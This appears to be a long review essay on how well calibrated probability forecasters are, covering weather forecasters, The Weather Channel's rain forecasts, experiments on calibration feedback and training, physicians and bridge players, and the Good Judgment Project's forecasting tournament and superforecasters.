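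The other two forecasters instead named a middle temperature and gave the probability that the actual temperature would fall within a range 5°F or 9°F wide around it. Their probabilities averaged 60% for the 5°F range and 80% for the 9°F range, but only 46% and 66% of 122 temperatures fell inside, so these forecasters were clearly overconfident.

Neither method was part of the forecasters' normal work, so lack of practice can't explain the difference between the pairs. The difference may arise because people find it easier to judge even odds than to assign a probability to a fixed range. But only two forecasters used each method, and the second pair may just have been more overconfident. Murphy and Winkler warned against generalizing from four forecasters.

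Although the results were good, the forecasters' ranges may have been too narrow at longer lead times (the time between a forecast and the event). For temperatures about 24 hours ahead, only 39.4% fell inside the 50% ranges and 66.7% inside the 75% ranges, compared with about 52% and 80% for 12 hours ahead. The forecasters had barely widened their ranges for the later period, with the 50% range going from 6.1°F to 6.4°F. With 66 forecasts in each group, the shortfalls at 24 hours are less than two standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

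A few years later, Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, brought together results from the national programme and from experiments, and concluded that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. The rain forecasts in their paper were also informative, with a skill score of about 31% measured against the base rate, as quoted by Bickel and Kim (2008) in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*.

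### Too much rain at The Weather Channel

Bickel and Kim tested whether the public could rely on a commercial forecaster's probabilities as stated. Every day from November 2004 to January 2006, they copied forecasts for that day and each of the next nine days from the website of The Weather Channel, a US television and internet company. They compared 169,163 of these forecasts with rain records from 42 places.

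Most of The Weather Channel's same-day rain forecasts of 40% or more were well calibrated, but the low ones weren't. When the forecast was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time, and these forecasts made up 28% of the same-day total. Overall, the same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, while it rained 18.0% of the time. The 20% forecasts account for about four fifths of that gap.

Bickel and Kim suggest that the company's software may have caused the errors. Its meteorologists didn't set the probability directly. They changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated all of these probabilities as nearly the same. This would explain why the errors were concentrated at the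 low end, although Bickel and Kim didn't test it by changing the program. Another possible explanation is that the company depends on its audience, and people complain more about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella for nothing, which gives it a reason to exaggerate small chances.

The excess is more surprising because the company's definition of its forecast should have made the probabilities too low. It defined the chance of rain in a 12-hour period as the highest chance in any single hour of that period. The chance of rain at some time in the 12 hours is at least that high, and often higher.

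Forecasters overestimated the chance of rain most from April to September, when their same-day forecasts averaged 26.2% and it rained 17.6% of the time. In the cooler months, the forecasts averaged 21.0% and it rained 18.1% of the time. Summer rain more often comes from small local storms, which may make it harder to forecast, but difficulty alone doesn't explain a bias because forecasters can always forecast the base rate.

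Forecasts for next week must have less resolution than forecasts for tomorrow, but they need not be less well calibrated. As the forecaster's information runs out, the probabilities should move towards the base rate and the skill score should fall towards zero. The Weather Channel's forecasts followed this pattern at lead times of up to about a week, but beyond that they did worse than forecasting the base rate every time.

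| Days ahead | Average forecast | How often it rained | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 23.2% | 18.0% | 35.9% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 21.2% | 32.4% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.1% | 16.1% |
| 6 | 23.1% | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| 7 | 19.8% | 21.2% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% | −12.0% |
| 9 | 23.0% | 20.9% | −8.2% |

The individual forecasts were far too confident, although the averages for days 7 and 9 look respectable. For eight days ahead, the most common forecast was 60%, given 4,082 times out of 16,815. Whatever probability was forecast for nine days ahead, it rained only 12% to 32% of the time, so a calibrated forecaster would have stayed within that range.

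The company almost never forecast a 50% chance of rain. When forecasting eight days ahead, it did so 95 times, compared with 1,255 times for 40%. Bickel and colleagues explain that the company deliberately avoided 50% because it thought people would take it to mean that the forecaster didn't know. But with a base rate of about 21%, a 50% forecast means that rain is more than twice as likely as usual. Saying 40% or 60% instead does little harm to any one forecast, but its only benefit is to make the forecaster look more confident.

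### Three providers compared

Despite The Weather Channel's record, the larger comparison by Bickel and colleagues does not support the idea that forecasters generally exaggerate the chance of rain. It covered the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and a smaller company, CustomWeather, at 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010.

The National Weather Service underestimated the chance of rain on average. Its warm-season forecasts for three days ahead averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of this gap may come from how the service displayed its forecasts. It didn't show a probability of 0% and usually didn't show 10% either, so Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%, as they thought most readers would. When a forecaster's 10% wasn't displayed, they therefore recorded it as 0%, which lowered the average forecast.

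CustomWeather's forecast chances of rain were also too low, with warm-season forecasts for the next day averaging 26.0% when rain fell 32.4% of the time. Its forecasts covered 24 hours instead of 12, so rain was more common in its record. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts for the warm season were 6.4 points too high on average in the earlier study, but 0.6 points too high in the later one. The two studies used different stations and years, so this doesn't prove that the company fixed the problem, but it fits the view that the cause was a policy or tool that could be changed.

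The National Weather Service did worse on the strict statistical test of calibration than its reputation would suggest. Among its next-day forecasts in the warm season, only those of 10% and 90% passed, although those of 20% and 30% came close. Rain was more common than forecasts of 40% to 80% implied, and those forecasts would have been better with five percentage points added to each. Bickel and colleagues suggest that forecasters were using 40%, for example, to cover everything from 40% to 50%.

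The test is very sensitive with this many forecasts, and the errors it found had little effect on the service's score, which gained about ten times as much from resolution as it lost to miscalibration. For next-day forecasts, the service's skill score was 46.9% in the cool season and 35.8% in the warm season, compared with 42.0% and 33.0% for The Weather Channel. The hours the forecasts covered sometimes favoured the service, but it was also ahead in the Northeast, where both providers' forecasts covered the same hours.

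The Weather Channel still made odd choices of number. It rained after 84% of its next-day forecasts of 70%, a higher share than after its next-day forecasts of 80%. It also made surprisingly few forecasts of 20% for three to seven days ahead, although 20% was close to the base rate and so the natural forecast for someone with little information. In the warm season, its forecasts varied more for eight and nine days ahead than for the next day, which made the longer-range forecasts look more confident even though the forecasters knew less.

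CustomWeather, by contrast, used every whole percentage. In most cases, rain was more common after a given forecast than after one that was one percentage point lower. A short list of allowed numbers makes records easier to check, but it discarded some useful information, at least in forecasts for the next few days.

### What people added to the guidance

By the 1970s rain forecasts were based partly on computer guidance, so a calibrated forecast doesn't prove that the person who issued it had good judgment. A computer simulated the coming weather, and a statistical procedure then calculated how often it had rained when the simulation had given similar results, such as a relative humidity of 80%. If the future resembled the past, probabilities based on those frequencies would be roughly calibrated without any human judgment.

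The third experiment by Murphy and Winkler separated the two contributions. In the winter of 1972–73, nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle made rain forecasts for seven places. They first looked at everything except the guidance and wrote down a probability. Then they looked at the guidance and wrote down a final one. Murphy and Winkler measured how far each forecaster moved:

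$$T = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{guidance} - \text{first}}$$

A value of 0 means the forecaster ignored the guidance, and 1 means they adopted it. The average was 0.18 in Great Falls and 0.20 in Seattle. A forecaster who started at 30% and then saw guidance of 80% typically ended up at about 40%.

The forecasters scored almost the same after seeing the guidance as before. In Seattle their first forecasts were better than the guidance, which gave an average chance of rain of 43% while they gave 35%. In Great Falls the guidance was slightly better. Forecasters in both places moved towards the guidance by about the same amount, which made the Great Falls forecasts a little better and the Seattle ones a little worse. Giving the guidance more weight in Great Falls and less in Seattle would have worked better, but the forecasters would have needed a record of how it performed locally.

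The calibration results followed the same pattern, with the forecasters closer to the diagonal in Seattle and the guidance closer in Great Falls. Many of the points were based on few forecasts, and none of the three sets fitted the diagonal well, so this isn't strong evidence for either the forecasters or the guidance.

The experiment may also understate the value of guidance. Forecasters saw it last, after they had made up their minds, and Murphy and Winkler expected it to have more influence if it came earlier. Both offices also covered mountainous country, and the guidance didn't yet account properly for terrain, so local forecasters had an advantage that they might not have had on the plains.

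Meteorologists at The Weather Channel regularly adjusted the computer-generated forecasts up to six days ahead and rarely touched the later ones. Bickel and Kim therefore attributed the poor results from day 7 onwards to the computer guidance alone, and concluded that the meteorologists added considerable skill to the earlier forecasts. They also attributed the excess of rain at the low end to the meteorologists' adjustments or the tool used to make them.

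That comparison is weaker than the one in Great Falls and Seattle, because nobody recorded what the unedited guidance would have been for the first six days. It may already have been better at short range than at long range. CustomWeather's forecasts also got much worse after six days, and its chief executive attributed this to the data rather than to people. The company's longer-range data didn't include usable probabilities, so it had been deriving them from predicted amounts of rain.

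Later evidence from the National Weather Service does support the value of human editing, at least when compared with raw model output. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues examined several years of forecasts from one of the service's national centres and found that its forecasters improved on the raw output of weather models. Raw output is easier to improve on than the guidance in Great Falls, where a statistical procedure had already turned the model's output into probabilities.

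## Which kinds of feedback teach calibration

Psychologists have tested parts of the weather forecasters' routine separately, mostly on students who answered quiz questions or forecast things like football results.

The experiments compare four kinds of feedback. With outcome feedback, a forecaster learns after each forecast whether the event happened. With calibration feedback, she sees how often events happened at each probability she gave, for instance that only 28 of the 40 events she called 90% likely happened. A bare score is a single number for her whole record, such as a Brier score of 0.21. Environmental feedback is information about the events themselves rather than her forecasts, such as how often it rains in May or which clouds bring rain.

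### Outcomes and scores on their own

Telling forecasters only how their predictions turned out usually helps them little. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) asked people for 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Before each session after the first, different groups received different kinds of feedback. Learning only the results had very little effect. In Fischer's *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting* (1982), people predicted the first-year grades of 40 college students from their sex, test scores and school grades. Learning the right answer after each prediction had no effect on performance.

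The likely reason is that a single outcome provides almost no evidence about calibration. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true only 65% of the time would have to remember and count them all to find out, and few people do that in their heads.

Outcomes can still change people's confidence when they are surprising. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes an experiment in which Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. In another experiment, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that outcomes help when they give people an accurate impression of how well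 they are doing, and so serve as crude calibration feedback.

The evidence on scores is mixed. Fischer paid some subjects according to a log score with a capped penalty. They gave far fewer extreme probabilities and got much better log scores, but their forecasts came no closer to those of a statistical model using the same data. They seem to have learned to avoid large penalties but not to read the evidence any better.

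*Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Önkal and Muradoglu, 1995) reports one of the more realistic comparisons. For four weeks, 68 business students in Turkey forecast the prices of 34 shares on the Istanbul exchange by dividing 100% among six ranges of weekly price change. One group saw the new prices, a second saw each price change marked beside their own forecasts, and a third also received a score and calibration feedback. Calibration improved in all three groups between the first week and the last. But only the third group improved its overall score, from a median of 0.887 to 0.818 on a version of the Brier score summed over the six ranges, where lower is better. The other two groups, at 0.882 and 0.891, still scored worse than the 0.833 they would have got by giving every range an equal chance.

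The gains in calibration are hard to interpret because every group received some feedback and the last week was easier than the first. Even the equal-chances forecast was better calibrated in the last week. In the second week, just after the first round of feedback, all three groups did about four to six times worse on the reliability term. A forecaster who copied the previous week's frequencies would have done almost as badly, so the market had probably changed direction, and most of the 34 shares had moved with it.

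### Showing people their own record

The best-known success is Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980). In 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each, people chose between two possible answers and gave the probability that their choice was right. After each session they received a calibration diagram and several scores, and discussed them with an experimenter for five or ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions gave the same pattern.

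One round of feedback could be enough because it takes mistakes that are easy to overlook in a long quiz and puts them together in one column of a table, where they are hard to explain away. In a later test by the same researchers, untrained people said they were 100% sure of 22% of their answers, and 15% of those answers were wrong. Over 200 questions, that is about 45 answers given with certainty, about seven of them wrong.

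Calibration feedback also worked in the experiment by Benson and Önkal. The improvement again came in a single step, but between the second and third sessions. With 55 forecasts per session, the first set of results may have been too noisy to learn much from. Telling people their resolution worked no better than telling them the outcomes, which makes sense, because knowing that you can't tell winners from losers doesn't help you tell them apart. Önkal and Muradoglu also cite two field studies from the 1980s in which calibration feedback helped working weather forecasters.

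Some feedback fails to reduce overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes asked people to judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and let them consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. People seldom looked at the equation, performed worse than it did and were highly overconfident. Neither outcome feedback nor ordinary calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence in the first two experiments. An enhanced form of calibration feedback reduced it in the third, and people then relied more on the equation and made better judgments. Overconfidence might also help explain why the forecasters in Great Falls moved so little towards their computer guidance, although nobody tested that.

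Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) thought such sudden learning meant people had only adjusted the numbers they reported. On this view, the feeling of being fairly sure stays the same, and the person learns to call it 75% instead of 90%. They added that the results didn't rule out a deeper problem in how people use information when they judge their confidence.

### Knowing more and being calibrated

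Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and resolution (which they call discrimination) respond to different training. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two named periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. After 100 slides, one group saw their own calibration diagrams and got a few minutes of advice, a second heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. Then everyone judged 100 new slides.

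Half of the slides in each set were hard and half were easy. Difficulty matters because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, with the switch at roughly 77% correct. Training that raises the number of right answers can therefore appear to correct overconfidence. Stone and Opel think this happened in a 1977 experiment on telling European from American handwriting. People who had studied samples got 71% right, compared with 51% for the rest, and also seemed better calibrated.

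The table gives the results for the hard slides. Overconfidence is the average probability people gave of being right minus the percentage they got right.

| Group | Overconfidence before and after (points) | Resolution before and after | Brier score before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
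| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve resolution. The lecture improved resolution, but on the easy slides it raised overconfidence from 4.1 to 11.2 points, even though the students got more answers right. They knew they had learned something but overestimated how much. Stone and Opel compare this with a 1965 experiment by Oskamp, in which clinical psychologists and students read more and more about one man's life. Their confidence in their answers about him rose steadily, but their accuracy barely changed.

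The evidence that the lecture improved resolution is stronger than the evidence that the feedback improved calibration. The fall in overconfidence on hard slides was only just statistically significant compared with the untrained group, and the improvement in the reliability term narrowly missed significance. The students had also received advice, especially to avoid extreme probabilities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the diagram from the effect of the advice. They followed the advice, and most of their later forecasts were between 30% and 70%, while the other groups used 0% and 100% more often than any other number.

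Calibration feedback also made students underconfident on the easy slides, where they went from 4.2 points of overconfidence to 2.2 points of underconfidence. They had learned to give less extreme numbers in general, even when more confidence would have been justified.

### Does it carry over to other tasks?

If people learn only to lower the probabilities they state, the training should help on new questions of about the same difficulty but not on others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others.

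They then tested how well the training lasted. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, gave 500 questions about city populations, distances and historical dates to 15 people they had trained between three months and a year earlier. They compared them with 12 untrained people and eight experts, who were psychologists and assistants familiar with research on overconfidence, including the two authors. The researchers measured how far each person's confidence rose when the questions got easier:

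$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{easy}} - \bar{r}_{\text{hard}}}{P_{\text{easy}} - P_{\text{hard}}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average stated probability of being right and $P$ is the proportion of right answers. The ideal value is 1, and someone who is equally confident about easy and hard questions gets 0.

| Group | Answers correct | Overconfidence (points) | Reliability term | Sensitivity |
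| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 68.4% | 5.7 | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| Trained | 66.7% | −2.9 | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75.0% | −6.8 | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

The trained group was clearly the best calibrated, so the effect of the training seems to have lasted for months. But its members were no better than untrained people at noticing which questions were hard. Across the whole experiment, people got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. Someone with that gap in accuracy and a sensitivity of 0.30 would state only about seven points more confidence on the easy questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore wondered whether the trained group had been lucky. They estimated that its members would show no bias on a test where they got 63% right, close to the 67% they had scored in their last round of training and on this test. On a much easier or harder test, their advantage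 might have disappeared.

All eight experts had studied other people's overconfidence for years, but they were underconfident themselves, apparently because they overcorrected. This left them about as badly calibrated as people who had never heard of the problem.

Intelligence analysts have shown the same pattern more recently. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The course combined repeated quizzes with outcome and calibration feedback, and taught techniques such as assuming that an answer is wrong and thinking of reasons why. The analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Their ranges were too narrow before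 the course and better afterwards. On the true-or-false statements, they were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident without making them better at judging when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone is an unlikely explanation, because calibration improved on one task and worsened on the other.

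*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports a more hopeful result. In the study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts of college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training unrelated to football modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. The training transferred to a new subject, but this doesn't contradict the other studies. If most of the students were already overconfident about football, simply lowering their probabilities would have been enough to improve their scores.

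### Bridge players and physicians

In some fields, people become well calibrated without taking a course. In bridge, one side commits to winning a certain number of tricks, and everyone at the table knows within minutes whether it succeeded. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren reported that expert players who gave probabilities of success were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Kelly and Mandel group experienced bridge players with weather forecasters and racetrack bettors as people who get timely feedback and are very well calibrated.

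Physicians also have plenty of experience, but it hasn't had the same effect on their calibration. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, studied physicians treating possible pneumonia patients at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the chance of pneumonia, even though they recognised which symptoms were more informative and appeared to use the base rate correctly.

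Senior physicians made the same error in a more recent study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*. After reading a case description, they put the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, when the scientific literature supported 46% to 65%. After a negative X-ray they put it at 50%, when the literature supported 10% to 19%. Caution may explain part of the overestimate, since missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than treating one that isn't there. That would be a good reason to treat patients even when the probability is low, but not to overstate the probability.

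Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition and Klein had studied its successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they mostly agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, with stable links between the cues an expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have had an adequate chance to learn those links through practice and prompt, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Collins, in *Expertise*, gives poker as an example, and describes the stock market as too irregular for anyone to learn.

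Weather forecasting and bridge meet both conditions. Medicine is a less clear case because a physician's feedback can be patchy. A patient who goes home with a cough and gets better, for example, may never have an X-ray. LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a guide to Kahneman's later book, still lists physicians alongside bridge players among the professionals who meet the conditions. The physicians in the clinic had evidently learned which symptoms mattered, so they had received enough feedback to acquire the kind of skill that Kahneman and Klein describe.

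The two conditions explain resolution better than they explain calibration. They concern whether a person can learn to read the cues, but someone who reads the cues well can still give the wrong probability. A forecaster can also be calibrated without a regular environment by always stating the base rate, as long as it holds steady, which it did not in Istanbul. The amateur bridge players played the same game as the experts and learned their results as quickly, yet they were overconfident.

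Feedback doesn't always reduce confidence, as Kahneman found when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army as a young man. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's predictions were nearly worthless, but he still felt, with each new candidate, that he could tell how well that person would do. The statistics covered the assessments as a whole, and a tally of his own stated probabilities might have been harder to ignore.

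Forecasters who get poor feedback are sometimes underconfident rather than overconfident. Intelligence analysts seldom get timely or thorough feedback on their accuracy, if they get any at all, but Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that found the analysts were underconfident. Related work found that underconfidence was greatest where analysts were probably under the most pressure to answer for their judgments. Analysts who expect to be blamed for a confident mistake have a reason to hedge, regardless of the feedback they get.

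### Which causes can be separated

Showing people their own record is the cause of good calibration with the best experimental support. Stone and Opel assigned students to groups at random, so differences in talent can't easily explain why one group's overconfidence fell more than another's. However, Kelly and Mandel cite an experiment by Du and colleagues in which adding calibration feedback to outcome feedback was no better than outcome feedback alone.

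Experimenters have also isolated outcome feedback, and it matters less than one might expect. The people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained became better calibrated without learning the right answer to any question. Somebody has to know the outcomes to draw the diagram, but the forecaster may not need to hear them one at a time. Quick outcomes may help mainly by letting an organisation compile a record while the forecasters are still in the job and the methods are still in use.

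There is also a theoretical argument for quick outcomes. Seidenfeld's forecasters were bound to expect good calibration, but they learned each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that without those outcomes, forecasters can expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain to each of ten towns in the path of one storm should expect rain in all ten or in none, which is a frequency of 100% or 0% rather than 30%. Kadane and Lichtenstein even suggest that training people in calibration may be misplaced.

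None of these experiments varied the number of similar cases by itself. A person needs enough forecasts for the diagram to be informative, but ten more sessions of 200 questions added little to the first, so more practice seems to have limited value after the initial correction. The experiments also didn't test known base rates alone. The art history lecture taught students to recognise styles, not how often each period came up. The physicians seemed to use base rates sensibly but still overestimated pneumonia.

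The effect of clear definitions is even harder to assess, because every quiz question has a definite answer. The St. Louis weather forecasters gave poor probabilities for rain somewhere in an area, but that event was unfamiliar to them and their usual checks didn't cover it. *Calibration of Probabilities*, the major review of the early research (reposted by Daily Speculations in 2023), also leaves open whether weather forecasters avoided the usual overconfidence when forecasting temperature because of training, experience, special instructions or something about temperature itself.

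Selection is the hardest cause to rule out in the professions. About a third of the people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments seemed to use probabilities quite well before any training. If such people are more likely to become expert bridge players, or to stay in a job that scores their forecasts, a profession could end up well calibrated even if its members learned nothing from feedback. To test this, researchers would have to measure forecasters before and after training and compare them with similar untrained people.

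## What forecasting tournaments added

A weather office forecasts the same kind of event every day, so it soon has a record long enough to check. Political questions don't repeat like that, so someone who gave Greece a 20% chance of leaving the euro learns very little about their calibration from the outcome.

Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) followed political experts whose forecasts weren't scored as part of their work. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that these experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. The figure was more than 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own fields and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside them. Because these two groups of forecasts differed in both time span and subject, the comparison doesn't show which difference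 mattered. But people who claimed expertise in a subject were no more accurate than those forecasting outside their field.

Moore and colleagues note that the experts had little practice and lacked rewards for accuracy, training in probabilities, and prompt, clear feedback. A tournament can supply all four.

### A substitute for daily repetition

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Participants forecast hundreds of different events rather than the same event repeatedly, and every forecast was scored by the same rule. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as a way to find out which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities on which topics.

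Each question had a deadline and clear rules for deciding the answer. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before January 1, 2012. Others were about the Syrian civil war, bond yields and Arctic sea ice. By the end of the third year, 344 questions had resolved. They stayed open for 114 days on average, and the average forecaster answered 65 of them.

Forecasters could change a probability whenever they liked, and their latest one stood until they changed it. The organisers scored each day separately and averaged the daily scores. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, a forecaster says 40% for the first 50 and 10% for the rest, and the event doesn't happen. The squared error is 0.16 on each of the first 50 days and 0.01 on each of the rest, so the score for the question is 0.085. This rewards people for returning to a question and reacting early to news.

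The tournament record contains less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people, but everyone who answered the same question, such as the one about Berlusconi, was scored against the same outcome. The forecasters were 65.4% confident on average, and the outcome they favoured happened 63.3% of the time. With 344 independent questions, the standard error of the 63.3% figure is about 2.6 points, however many people take part, so the overall overconfidence of 2.1 points could be chance. Comparisons between groups that answered the same questions are more trustworthy, because a surprising outcome worsens every group's results.

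### What training and teams changed

Five university research groups competed. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Tetlock, used the tournament to run experiments. The project did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups after two years.

The project randomly assigned its volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and to receive training or not within each arrangement (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The training took about 45 minutes and covered finding a reference class (a set of similar past cases used to estimate a base rate), averaging several estimates, and watching for errors such as overconfidence. It also included a short quiz in which people rated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been, similar to the calibration feedback that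 worked in the laboratory. Team members never met in person, but they could share news and criticise each other's reasoning on a website.

The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made the forecast. The scores are on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, where a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
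| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Teams scored better than individuals in every period. Training improved the scores of people who worked alone by a few hundredths of a point, but it clearly helped teams only in the middle period. The comparison may understate the effect of training because some of the "untrained" people had taken a different course the year before.

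*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on all four years of the training. The training improved Brier scores by 10% to 12% in the first two years and by 6% to 7% in the last two. The later versions covered more material, including a unit on political science, but still took less than an hour.

It isn't clear which part of the course helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of its principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Only the use of comparison classes (also called reference classes) was associated with significantly better scores. Writing post-mortems was linked to worse scores, probably because people write them after a forecast has gone badly. These are correlations, so they don't prove that any principle made forecasts better or worse.

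Brier scores mix calibration with resolution, so Moore and colleagues also measured overconfidence directly. Over three years, they compared the probability each person gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often those outcomes happened.

| Group | Average confidence | How often right | Overconfidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
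| Individuals, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training reduced overconfidence mostly by lowering confidence, as calibration feedback did for Stone and Opel's students. Working in teams raised accuracy more than it raised confidence. The reduction in overconfidence was statistically significant for trained people who worked alone, but not for untrained people who worked in teams.

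Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a measure of average overconfidence, but Mellers and colleagues found a similar pattern with a reliability term. Training improved reliability in both years, though the effect was only just significant, and teams improved it in the second year. Training and teams also improved resolution, with much stronger statistical evidence. So 45 minutes of advice improved resolution, which calibration feedback alone had failed to do in the laboratory. This may be because the training told people to look up base rates, so they could learn about the events as well as about themselves.

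The most confident forecasts were the worst calibrated. People said 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, and those forecasts were right 84% of the time. When they said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

### Good calibration from the start

Even the untrained individuals were fairly well calibrated. They were overconfident by 4.3 points, compared with about 9 in earlier studies, most of which didn't involve forecasting, and 12 among Tetlock's experts. Their feedback was a Brier score and a place on a leaderboard. Laboratory studies of feedback that consisted only of scores like these had found mixed results.

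Experience doesn't explain it either. Moore and colleagues found that people in their second or third year were no better calibrated than people in their first. Chang and colleagues found the same for accuracy. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both averaged 0.39. People who revised their forecasts more often did score better, but they chose how often to revise, and the keener ones may already have been better forecasters.

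Most of what made these people well calibrated was therefore in place when they started. They were unusual volunteers: nearly all had a degree, more than a quarter had a doctorate, and they had completed about two hours of tests and exercises to get in. Moore and colleagues doubt that education explains their calibration, because it only weakly predicted performance within the group. The project also made people give every possible outcome a probability, adding up to 100%, which other research had found to reduce overconfidence. Everyone also knew they would be scored. Since these conditions applied to all the forecasters, the experiment can't separate their effects.

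Some of the contrast with Tetlock's experts may come from the questions. The tournament's questions were mostly about the next few months, and its forecasters weren't chosen as specialists in the topics. The closest match in Tetlock's study is experts' short-term forecasts outside their own fields, which were overconfident by about 3 points. The tournament's untrained volunteers did no better than that.

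Moore and colleagues also compare their forecasters with meteorologists. The tournament forecasters had a Brier score of 0.14 in the last week of a question, and the meteorologists had 0.13 for next-day rain. That is a respectable result for the tournament forecasters, but a Brier score alone is weak evidence about calibration.

### Picking the superforecasters

After the first year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, "superforecasters" and put them in five teams of 12. If they had mainly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, an effect known as regression to the mean.

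Superforecasters beat everyone else by a wide margin. They scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, 0.19 in the middle and 0.07 in the last week, compared with 0.40, 0.28 and 0.16 for trained teams (lower is better). They also had better calibration and higher resolution than the trained teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that superforecasters kept up their accuracy for two years running.

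AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of forecasters in the top 2% kept that status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean. If they had reached the top 2% by luck alone, only about one in 50 would have repeated it, so most of the ranking must reflect lasting differences between forecasters.

It is harder to say how much of that was skill the superforecasters already had. The project would have needed to send a random half of the top 60 back to ordinary teams to find out, and it didn't. Being on an elite team may have improved members' forecasts about as much as fading luck worsened them, which would explain why the group's average held up. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, a summary of the research, says that members of elite teams were more likely than others to share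 news and ask each other questions.

Superforecasters also worked much harder than members of ordinary teams. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6, and answered 95 questions, compared with 61. Because the tournament scored forecasts every day, someone who updated eight times got credit for news that others missed. Someone with equal judgment who only had time for one forecast per question might score much worse.

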